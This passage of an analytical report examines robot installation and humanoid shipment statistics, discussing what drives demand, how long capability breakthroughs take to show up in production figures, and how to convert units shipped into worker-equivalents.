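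Smaller national markets depend even more on a single industry. Car makers bought 47% of Canada's robots and 63% of Mexico's in 2024, and IFR says Canadian installations largely follow the car industry's investment cycles. In such a market, one or two new plants can cause a rise that looks like a national trend.

### Ageing and the demand for robots

Labour shortages affect robot adoption more slowly than car sales do. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms automate partly because ageing makes middle-aged workers scarce, and these workers do most manual production work. To test this, they used IFR's robot stocks for 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They left out Japan and Russia, whose figures had changed too much in coverage. Their main equation, in simplified form, is

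ΔR / L = β × ageing + controls + error

The left side is the average yearly increase in a country's robots per thousand industrial workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo kept the number of workers, L, at its 1990 level so that later job losses would not look like growth in robot use. They measured ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of workers aged 56 or over to those aged 21 to 55. The controls include region, income, population and schooling.

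In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimate, β is 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. The ageing measure is about 20 percentage points higher for Germany than for the United States. By this estimate, that difference leads to about 0.15 more robots per thousand workers in Germany each year, or three more over the whole period, which is half of the actual gap between the two countries. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries, though Acemoglu and Restrepo also write "close to a half" in their introduction.

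A correlation between ageing and robot adoption could be misleading if automation affected migration and so changed the age of the workforce. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the analysis with ageing predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and got a similar result. They also found that ageing countries bought more of other automation equipment, such as numerically controlled machines, but not more manual machine tools or computers. This supports the idea that firms were replacing scarce manual workers and not just buying more equipment of every kind.

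The study is good evidence on why some countries have more robots than others, but not on why installations rose in a particular year. A workforce ages little in a year, so ageing can't explain a 20% jump in China's installations. Germany and South Korea are also ageing quickly, but both installed fewer robots in 2025. Ageing does give Chinese factories a reason to keep adding robots even if robot AI stops improving. The IFR expects China's labour shortage to support demand until 2029.

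### Chinese policy and subsidies

Jane Heffner, who became IFR's president in 2026, attributes China's success in modernising its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 puts robots at the centre of industrial policy and is meant to direct AI research towards physical uses. According to IFR, thousands of regional and sectoral plans must follow it.

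Like ageing, a strategy that has been in place for ten years is a weak explanation for a change in a single year, and the new plan started too late to have caused the 2025 rise. Policy may still have made factories more willing to buy robots. One of its aims is self-reliance, and Chinese suppliers' share of their home market grew from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024. In 2025, however, installations of foreign robots in China grew by 27%, compared with 15% for Chinese ones. Foreign suppliers therefore provided about 34,000 of the 59,000 additional robots, so support for Chinese robot makers can't have caused most of the increase. Subsidies to the factories that buy robots could have, if those factories were free to choose foreign brands.

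The size of the state's support does not show how much it affected demand. IFR's *China to invest 1 trillion yuan in robotics and high tech industries* reports a sum that also covers other industries. To estimate a subsidy's effect, an analyst needs to know which buyers received it and when, and then compare them with similar buyers who did not.

A subsidy's effect on installations can be clear when the subsidy has a definite end, as in Britain. British factories installed a record 3,800 robots in 2023, which IFR attributes to a tax credit called the "super-deduction" that ended after the first quarter of that year. Installations then fell by 35% to 2,500. The tax credit may therefore have added about 1,300 robots to the 2023 count, although some buyers may only have moved up later purchases.

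The rise in 2025 fits investment by established customers in China better than a worldwide improvement in robots. Better AI would most plausibly have created new demand in Chinese metalworking and American food production, which together added about 25,000 robots. Nobody has shown that AI was responsible for these additions, and other causes could explain them.

### Who buys humanoids, and for what

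For humanoids, the buyer's purpose matters more than the country, because many buyers don't want the robot to do productive work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, discussed the federation's first humanoid count in a Reuters interview, published in The Business Times as *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. She said that research institutions and companies generating data for AI models had bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Car makers, who were among the first industrial customers, had only "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

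Smart Analytics Global, a research firm in California, gives a different impression. It estimates that makers worldwide shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, with more than 70% for industrial and commercial use, up from about 50% a year earlier (reported by the Emirati news agency WAM, 2026). Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, also reports a shift towards industry.

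The mix of buyers may well have changed between 2025 and 2026, but the two accounts may also divide buyers differently. WAM's report does not define "industrial and commercial". Humanoids that greet shoppers or are rented out to dance at product launches have a commercial use, and a technology firm that buys humanoids to record training data could also count as a commercial customer.

The Chinese maker Unitree has published more detail about its customers. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) breaks down the company's humanoid revenue by customer for the first nine months of 2025.

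| Type of customer | Share of Unitree's humanoid revenue |
|---|---|
| Research and education | 73.6% |
| Commercial consumption, such as demonstrations and displays | 17.4% |
| Industrial applications | 9.01% |

Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* likewise lists universities and research institutes as the main customers for Unitree's humanoids. It also describes the company's performances on Chinese television's Spring Festival Gala as important for its consumer business.

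Industrial and commercial customers together provided about 26% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. Smart Analytics Global credits Unitree with 5,900 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. If 26% of those went to industrial and commercial customers, other makers would have had to sell about 90% of their humanoids to the same kinds of customers for the overall share to reach 70%. Unitree's customers may have changed since 2025, and its revenue shares may not match its unit shares, but 90% is high enough to suggest that the category behind the 70% figure is broad.

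Few of Unitree's humanoids went to factories in 2025. Its humanoid revenue that year was 868 million yuan, according to *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, China Securities Journal, 2026). If the industrial share stayed at 9% all year, industrial customers spent about 78 million yuan, which would buy fewer than 500 robots at the average price of 167,600 yuan given in eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*.

No single customer bought a large fleet either. Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, reports that the company's five largest customers accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue. The largest, a European customer, spent about 53 million yuan on all products, which would have bought roughly 300 humanoids at the average price.

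Lower prices explain part of the growth. Unitree's average humanoid price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan, partly because it introduced a smaller model in 2024. A laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore buy about 3.5 times as many robots. Lower prices can't explain all of the growth, because Unitree's humanoid revenue also rose about eightfold in 2025, from 107 million yuan.

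AI played a limited part in these sales. Unitree lists twelve core technologies in the prospectus, ten of them in mass production. One of the ten is motion control that uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It lets the robots dance, box and withstand knocks, which is useful to performers and to researchers who need a sturdy machine. Unitree's general AI model, which should eventually let a humanoid do many tasks in many places, is still in "basic research". An early version completed twelve handling tasks in the company's own tests, but Unitree released it in January 2026, after the 2025 sales.

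Humanoid shipments in 2025 are some evidence that AI had improved how robots move, but much weaker evidence that humanoids could do a worker's job. IFR points out that different companies may develop the body and the AI at different times, so sales of bodies can grow well before the AI is ready.

### Robots that companies buy to train AI

Developers of robot AI have no supply of recorded movements comparable to the enormous amount of existing text that developers of language models could start with, so many of them create their own recordings. People guide a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The developers then train a model on many such recordings. To collect recordings faster, they need more robots.

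When developers buy a robot to collect training data, the purchase shows that someone has invested in robot AI and expects it to succeed. It doesn't show that the AI works, because the model still lacks the data they bought the robot to collect.

Shipments could even move in the opposite direction from capability. Developers may buy more robots to collect examples when a model learns slowly, and fewer once they find a method that needs fewer examples or works in simulation. An analyst who can't separate robots bought for training from those bought for productive work could mistake slow progress for fast progress.

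Public money adds to the demand. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes the Chinese government's promise to support building training and testing infrastructure. If a state-backed training centre buys a hundred humanoids, shipments rise by a hundred, even if no factory would pay the same price for them.

Investors can make the problem worse if they treat shipments as proof of demand. Their money lets robot makers expand and AI developers buy more robots for training, which raises shipments and attracts more investors. Such money was plentiful in August 2026, when Unitree sold shares on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Bidders in one part of the offering applied for about 2,760 times the number of shares first set aside for them, according to China Daily.

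China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots on 27 November 2025. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said more than 150 companies were making very similar robots, which could flood the market and crowd out real research. The agency gave this warning even though the ruling Communist Party had named the industry as one of six new drivers of economic growth.

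The delivery figures for 2025 support her concern. In Omdia's count, all companies other than the three leading Chinese makers delivered only about 2,900 humanoids combined. Even if the other 150 or so Chinese companies had made all of those, they would have delivered an average of about 20 each. That is closer to a run of prototypes and demonstration models than to regular production for factories.

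## How to estimate the delay between capability and shipments

Humanoid shipments in 2025 outpaced the robots' capabilities. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, shipments would instead lag behind capability while manufacturers built factories and found parts. The public would learn of the increase in shipments even later, after research firms had counted the robots and published the results.

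Denain and Rivière estimated the manufacturing part of this delay in their April 2026 study for Epoch AI. They assumed that a breakthrough makes demand nearly unlimited and money no obstacle, so only factories, workers and parts limit production.

### Growth before a breakthrough

Robot production is already growing, so the effect of a breakthrough is the growth above the existing trend. Denain and Rivière fitted that trend to production from 2022 to 2025 and expressed it as a doubling time. If production doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, which gives the last column below.

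| Form | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Drones | 33 months | 1.29 |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 1.22 |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 1.09 |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because the researchers and marketers who buy most humanoids now are a poor guide to later demand. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which they consider very speculative. They still count the trend as some evidence, because humanoid shipments have grown faster than those of many products at a similar stage and makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines. They trust the quadruped trend more because customers already use quadrupeds for inspection and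 security.

Later figures suggest that humanoid growth has slowed a little. Counterpoint Research's own summary, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, gives the same number for 2025 as Epoch AI. Its *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) cites Counterpoint's count of more than 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months. Growth within the year was slower. If it was steady, 22,000 robots in the first two quarters and 16,000 in the third imply growth of about 29% a quarter, a doubling time of roughly eight months.

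### What sudden demand did to production in wartime

To see how much a breakthrough might speed up production, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which demand for a complicated product rose suddenly. The table gives each product's growth factors before and after the shock, and the ratio between the two.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
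| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range leaves out the two extremes, rubber and drones. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and building the industry took four years even with enormous government funding. The drone figures are harder to interpret because Denain and Rivière write that makers went from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, and growth of 32% a year could not achieve that during the war. The figures may cover a wider class of drones than their label describes.

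Applying the 1.4–2.2 range to robots gives doubling times of about 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière first assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when production would be about 200,000 a year. Nine months corresponds to a growth factor of 2.5 a year, which a shock would raise to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of such growth gives

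200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

Denain and Rivière round this to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They are unsure whether the wartime comparison is too generous. Governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, and no robot company can give such orders. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any of these wartime products did.

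### Factories and reducers

Denain and Rivière also estimated directly what would limit robot makers, because past growth rates don't show this. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think Chinese firms with unlimited money could open robot factories in 6–9 months, compared with the usual 10–12. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing American car plant in 6–10 months.

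An estimate of the delay is also too short if it leaves out the time a factory needs to reach full output after it opens. Tesla removed two car production lines in Fremont, California, in 46 days to make room for its Optimus humanoid, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). By October 2026 the company had installed most of a line designed for up to a million robots a year and had made its first production models. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected to need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, because engineers still had to get about 10,000 components and production parts right.

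To estimate the factory space required, Denain and Rivière used RoboFab, a plant of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics. It makes 150–500 robots a year in 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000. If it reaches 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. These would take 40,000 construction workers to build and 40,000–120,000 people to run. The estimate is optimistic about RoboFab, since 60% of its target is at least twelve times its current output.

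Parts set a lower limit than factory space. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful, but high-precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20–40 of them. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

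planetary reducers: 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

cycloidal reducers: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

strain wave reducers: 12 million ÷ 12 = 1 million humanoids

The supply of the scarcest types of reducer limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. The real limit is lower, because this estimate assumes that humanoids get every reducer, including those that now go into industrial robots and other machines. More dexterous hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot.

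The limit should rise over time, because reducer makers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip factories. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on existing plans. They think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase is plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

### Production by the end of 2030

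Denain and Rivière then combined these limits to estimate output at the end of 2030, following a shock at the end of 2027. Makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of rapid growth in humanoids and quadrupeds. Drone production could rise sooner, because makers can assemble drones without specialised factories. All the estimates are annualised, meaning that output at the end of 2030 is scaled up to a full year.

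| Form | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Possible only if much goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Reaching the lowest humanoid estimate would not be evidence of a breakthrough. Even without a sudden jump in capability, four more doublings of nine months each would raise production from 200,000 to 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030, and the reducer supply that Denain and Rivière expect under existing plans could support nearly as many. Production of two or three million humanoids a year in 2030 would therefore not be enough alone to show that robots had suddenly become much more capable.

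The same number would be more surprising to anyone who expected slower growth. 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*, a Taiwanese news report, cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC of more than 750,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. But IDC had just raised that forecast by about half, so it is not a firm baseline either.

### When the statistics would show a breakthrough

Suppose robots become able to do most manual work on 1 January 2028, when makers are producing 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that rate every nine months. New Chinese factories open nine months later, and growth then speeds up by a factor of 2.2, the top of Epoch AI's range.

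| Year | Humanoids without a breakthrough | Humanoids with a breakthrough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 329,000 | 341,000 | 4% |
| 2029 | 829,000 | 1,628,000 | 96% |

The 2028 count would change by only 4%, since the new factories would contribute for just three months. Research firms disagree by far more than that about how many humanoids exist. The 2029 count would be the first to show the breakthrough clearly. If growth sped up by a factor of only 1.4, even that count would be just 33% above the trend.

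Publication adds more delay. Robotics and Automation News (2026) published Counterpoint Research's total for 2025 on 30 January 2026, while IFR publishes its main figures in September. A reader of annual statistics would therefore learn of the breakthrough in January 2030 at the earliest, two years after it happened, or in September 2030 from IFR. The delay would be shorter if makers had spare capacity at the time of the breakthrough, and longer if most of the new factories were in the West.

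A similar calculation shows when an observer would learn that the world was making a million humanoids a year. Starting from 16,000 in 2025, production must double

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 6 times

If humanoid production doubles every six months, the first twelve-month period in which makers produce a million humanoids will end about 36 months after the end of 2025. It will end after about 54 months if the doubling time is nine months, and 72 months if it is twelve. Monthly output reaches a rate of a million a year about five and a half months before the period ends. The table below assumes that quarterly counts appear about nine weeks after the quarter ends, as the count for the third quarter of 2026 did, and that annual counts appear in January or September.

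| Doubling time | Rate reaches 1 million a year | Quarterly count shows it | First calendar year above 1 million | Annual count appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | July 2028 | December 2028 | 2028 | January or September 2029 |
| 9 months | January 2030 | June 2030 | 2030 | January or September 2031 |
| 12 months | June 2031 | December 2031 | 2031 | January or September 2032 |

The wait for annual data is longest when output doubles every nine months. Output would reach a rate of a million a year just after the end of 2029, so the total for 2029 would be only about 645,000, and the observer would have to wait for the 2030 total. With quarterly counts, the observer would know seven months sooner.

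The six-month path predicts 64,000 humanoids in 2026 and the nine-month path about 40,000, so a total near 54,000 would fall between them. Staying on the six-month path until 2028 would require world production of reducers to about double from its level when Denain and Rivière made their estimate, even if humanoid makers used every reducer. They expect production to grow by that much by 2028 on existing plans, but no more.

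### If AI directs the expansion

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues imagine a much faster expansion in AI 2027 (2025), a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one version, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and by the end of 2028 the United States and China are making a million new robots a month. That is 12 million a year, more than Epoch AI's plausible range for humanoids in 2030. If all of them were humanoids and production began at 200,000 a year, output would have to double about every two months. But the scenario includes a variety of robots. Makers already produce nearly three million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners, so a million a month would be remarkable only if the new robots could do much more.

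In the scenario, companies convert existing factories much as car makers did in the Second World War. AI plans the work in special economic zones with few regulations and instructs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligences could manage this conversion about five times as fast as it happened in the war, though they say they are very uncertain.

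They expect a robot economy that could supply all its needs to double in about a year. One of their reasons is that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces 750,000 cars of about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons a year, and they estimate that the plant itself weighs well under a million tons. This is weak support for a one-year doubling time, because a car factory assembles parts from other factories, which rely on mines and mills for materials, and a self-sufficient robot economy would have to reproduce those factories, mines and mills too. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that early growth could be even faster than self-sufficiency allows, because the robot economy could still buy what it needed from the human one.

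Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this kind of growth an "industrial explosion", and the AI 2027 team broadly agrees with its account. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers at first and robots to replace them later. It also expects growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience, because under Wright's law a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Superintelligence could add a one-off gain by learning more from each robot built.

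*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025), an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applies the same pattern to humanoids. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, ten doublings would reduce the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. Todd thinks makers could produce a billion a year within five years by converting the car industry, which already handles a comparable amount of material. But a billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 2,000 times the present world output of these parts, and car factories can't easily make up the shortfall.

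The differences between Epoch AI's estimates and the faster scenario come mostly from these assumptions:

| Assumption | Denain and Rivière | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the expansion | human engineers and managers | superintelligent AI |
| Robots building robots | left out of the estimates | central to growth |
| What most new capacity makes | robots to meet customers' demand | more factories |
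| Regulation | close to present conditions | few rules in special zones |
| Robot designs | similar to present ones | much better and cheaper to make |
| Speed of factory conversion | close to the fastest recent cases | five times as fast as in the Second World War |

Both accounts assume that investors would provide as much money as the expansion could use. Denain and Rivière also agree that robots building robots would shorten their estimates, but only after the first few waves of production, when enough capable robots were in use. The accounts therefore disagree mainly about the first year or two. The faster scenario is right only if AI can speed up construction and production while humans still do most of the physical work.

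Tesla's experience in Fremont shows why the delay is uncertain. The company cleared the site in weeks but expected to spend more than a year getting the production process right. Better AI could shorten that period by finding faults in designs before anyone builds them. It could do less to speed up tests of how long a joint lasts, or to relieve Tesla's shortage of rare-earth magnets from China.

A participant in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in Asterisk magazine, gave a much longer estimate of 10–20 years from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He compared robots to Waymo's self-driving taxi service, which needs years to expand even though the technology basically works.

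The faster scenario would also make shipments a worse indicator. A robot used only to build factories in the zone where it was made is never sold to an outside customer, so sales figures would miss it. Production figures would include it if the maker reported it.

### Signs that move before shipments

Factory construction can give more than a year's notice of rising shipments. Tesla had begun production in Fremont by October 2026, but the Russian report puts deliveries to outside customers after the end of 2027. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that these deliveries could begin during 2027. Planned output is a less reliable indicator than the factory's construction. Musk's target is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), but he warned of setbacks. Agility's target for RoboFab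 is at least twenty times the plant's present output, so an analyst should record a factory's actual output as well as its owner's target.

Component output usually changes a few months before robot shipments do, because manufacturers need the parts before they can assemble the robots. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). At 20–40 joints per humanoid, a million would be enough for 25,000–50,000 robots, close to expected worldwide shipments for 2026. EYOU is only one supplier, so its forecast implies rapid growth in humanoids, large sales for other kinds of robots, or customers stockpiling parts, unless it is too optimistic.

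Total sales of a component are a weaker signal while humanoids are a small part of demand. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts China's market for harmonic reducers (also called strain wave reducers) at 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 and an expected 4.8 billion in 2026. That is 26% growth in a year when humanoid shipments were on course to triple, though falling prices may hide some of the growth in units. Profits are even harder to interpret. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports double-digit profit growth at the Taiwanese firm Apex Dynamics, but profits can rise because of prices or other products.

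Orders come earlier than most component purchases, but customers can cancel them. Repeat orders are better evidence of capability, especially from a factory that has used the robots for several months and pays full price. Even then, the analyst must know what the customer uses the robots for. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes institutional customers buying robots again from Booster Robotics, but the company's main markets are developers, education and robot competitions.

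When buyers speculate, shipments and all of these signs can rise before capability does. IT之家 reports that theme parks, shops and other public places provided most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether the robots were useful. Counterpoint Research had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of installations in 2027, but it put manufacturing at 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and warehousing and logistics at 5%. Shipments could meet the firm's forecast of more than 100,000 cumulative installations by 2027 without the industrial use it expected.

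Companies that build factories on speculation now could shorten the delay after a real breakthrough. If Tesla's line in Fremont reaches its planned capacity, it could make five times as many humanoids a year as Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world at the end of 2027. Makers would then already have factories when robots became capable, although they would still need enough reducers to use that capacity.

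## How to convert units shipped into work done

About a dozen humanoids at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of car wheel bearings, handled about 60,000 parts in a year, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A single AgiBot robot at a factory in Nanchang handles about 3,000 tablet computers per shift, based on figures in IIoT World, so it would handle 60,000 in 20 shifts. Yet ZhaoFeng's robots count about twelve times as much in shipment statistics.

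AgiBot's figures are uncertain. IIoT World reports 310 tablets an hour but also a cycle of 19–20 seconds, which would limit a robot handling one tablet per cycle to about 190 an hour. Even at 190 an hour, it would reach 60,000 in about 33 shifts. The tasks also differ, and an oily bearing may be harder to grip than a tablet.

### A simple estimate of worker-equivalents

A worker-equivalent is the work of one full-time person. An analyst can estimate how many worker-equivalents a group of robots provides as

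W = N × u × h × s − L

N is the number of robots in service, u is the share of them in productive use, and h is the hours a robot works relative to a full-time person. The robot's speed, s, is measured relative to a person on the same task and counts only work the robot does correctly. L is the human labour, in full-time people, spent supervising, remotely operating and repairing the robots.

Suppose a company has 100 robots and half are in productive use. Each of those works twice a person's hours at 40% of a person's speed, and ten people look after the robots. The net gain is the work of 100 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 − 10 = 30 people.

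If the human labour grows with the number of robots running, the formula becomes

W = N × u × h × (s − r)

where r is the number of people needed per running robot. A robot that works at 30% of human speed therefore saves no labour if three people look after every ten robots.

AgiBot introduced a similar measure called Worken in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes it as the number of active robots multiplied by their autonomous hours and by an efficiency ratio, which compares completed work with a benchmark for the task. Worken leaves out time under remote control because it counts only autonomous hours, but it doesn't subtract the time people spend supervising and repairing the robots. A low benchmark would also inflate it.

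| Term | Best evidence | What analysts often use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in service | recall filings, owners' records | the sum of past shipments |
| Share in productive use | surveys of buyers, repeat orders | the type of buyer |
| Hours | operating logs | the length of a factory shift |
| Speed | output beside a person on the same task | the maker's own estimate |
| Human labour | staff rosters, logs of interventions | nothing, so the term becomes zero |

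### What factories have reported

Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 humanoids are 30–50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (carried in The Irish Times as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). UBTech has little reason to understate its robots' productivity, so the true figure is probably no higher than 50%. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027.

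Other factory robots have similar speeds. ZhaoFeng's humanoids take 35–40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15, which is 38–43% of the worker's speed. A fixed robotic arm can do such a job in as little as ten seconds but can't easily adapt when the production line changes. The sewing-equipment company Aitu puts its prototype for clothing factories at 20–30% of human efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report. All these speeds come from companies that make or use the robots.

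The best-known factory trial gives a good record of hours but no comparison with human workers. Two humanoids from the American company Figure loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts in 11 months. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates a rate of just under 72 parts an hour and notes that carmakers publish almost no cycle times for people doing the same job. BMW's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, did tell the New York Times that humanoids are "still slower than humans", as quoted in AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*.

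The two robots averaged 625 hours each over 11 months, about a third of the 1,830 or so that a full-time person working 2,000 hours a year would work in that time. Figure describes ten-hour shifts every weekday, which would total almost 2,400 hours per robot over the whole period. The difference may be because the shifts started partway through the trial or because only one robot worked at a time. Batteries also limit working hours, since most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*.

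ZhaoFeng's robots worked far less. City News Service reports about 1,000 hours of running time without specifying whether this is the total or the average per robot. It is probably the total, or about 80 hours per robot in a year, because a dozen robots running for 1,000 hours each would have handled only five parts an hour apiece, though their cycle time allows at least 90. A skilled worker could have loaded all 60,000 parts in 250 hours, so each robot did about 1% of a full-time worker's annual work.

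Human help is the term that companies report least. The BMW trial had targets for cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions, according to Assembly Magazine (2025), but Figure's list of highlights omits the intervention count. Success rates allow a rough estimate of how often robots need help. At the carmaker Xiaomi, two humanoids fitted nuts with a 76-second cycle and succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, which means four or five failures an hour at each workstation. In a trial described by Siemens, a humanoid moved 60 boxes an hour with a success rate above 90%, so it could have failed up to six times an hour.

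If each failure took a person two minutes to deal with, these robots would need 9–12 minutes of human time an hour, which makes r about 0.15–0.2. Uptime is a poor measure of autonomy. In the Siemens trial, for example, the robot was available for more than eight hours, but the target for continuous autonomous work was 30 minutes.

Setting up a robot also takes labour. The humanoids at ZhaoFeng needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold parts steadily, and a person has to change the Walker S2's hands between tasks. Robots can also leave the factory after delivery. When a journalist from 潮新闻 visited the carmaker Zeekr, its humanoids had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment, though they would still have counted as delivered.

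### A low and a high case for humanoids

Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to the IDC count in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). About 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, according to the IDC breakdown in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). That leaves at most 31% for industry, shops, logistics and tourism. The high case below assumes that all of that 31% do productive work. The low case uses Interact Analysis's estimate of about 10% for 2025.

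| Term | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in service | 25,000 | 25,000 | IDC's count; assumes that none has been retired |
| Share in productive use | 10% | 31% | estimates for 2025 and 2026; high case assumes that all 31% work |
| Hours relative to a person | 1/3 | 2 | BMW trial; assumption of two full shifts |
| Speed relative to a person | 30% | 50% | UBTech's range; assumes that other makers' robots are similar |
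| People per running robot | 0.2 | 0.05 | both assumptions: two minutes per failure, or one person for 20 robots |
| Worker-equivalents | about 80 | about 7,000 | calculated |

A fleet of 25,000 humanoids could do the work of anywhere from 80 to 7,000 people. Operating hours account for a factor of six in this range, speed after subtracting human labour for a factor of 4.5, and the share of robots in productive use for a factor of three. Operating logs would therefore narrow the range more than a better count of shipments would.

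The high case could count the robots' extra hours twice. Tam's estimate of 30–50% may describe speed on a task, or it may describe output over a whole day, including any extra hours the robot works. If it already includes those hours, h should be 1 and the high case falls to about 3,500 people. The true figure could also be below the low case, which assumes that each productive robot does a tenth of a person's work before subtracting human labour, ten times as much as the robots at ZhaoFeng did.

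Slow robots can still be worth buying if they work long enough. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that 80% of human efficiency might be enough because robots need no breaks or holidays. In the high case, raising the speed from 50% to 80% would increase the work done by two-thirds, to that of about 11,600 people, with no additional shipments. A software update to robots already sold could produce some of that gain.

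### Robotaxis: rides, miles and remote helpers

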